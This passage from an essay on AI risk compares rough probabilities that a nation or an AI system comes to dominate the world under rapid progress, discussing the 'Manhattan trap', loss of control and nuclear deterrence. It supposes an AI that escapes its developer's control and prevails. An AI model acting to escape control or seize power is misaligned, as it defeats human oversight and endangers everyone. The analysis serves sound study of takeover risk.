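The fourth row is a rough version of the Manhattan trap. Very rapid progress doubles both the chance that a country gets a large enough lead and the chance that people lose control. The nation's result rises only from 0.017 to 0.019, while the AI's doubles. The trap is not inevitable, though. If the same progress also doubled the chance of overcoming nuclear deterrence, the nation's result would reach 0.038, more than twice its starting value but still about a quarter of the AI's.

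The example doesn't show that an AI system is the most likely holder. In the last row, where the AI is less likely to prevail, the nation's result is slightly higher. The AI's result is high partly because its calculation has fewer steps. A single step, "the AI prevails", covers getting money, finding people or robots to do physical work, and dealing with rival AI systems, whereas the nation's calculation has separate steps for several of its difficulties.

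The three original results add up to about 0.11. AI had a 0.5 chance of becoming capable enough, which leaves about 0.39 for futures in which it does but nobody dominates the world. These include futures in which the developer controls its AI but has no lasting lead, and others in which the AI escapes and loses.
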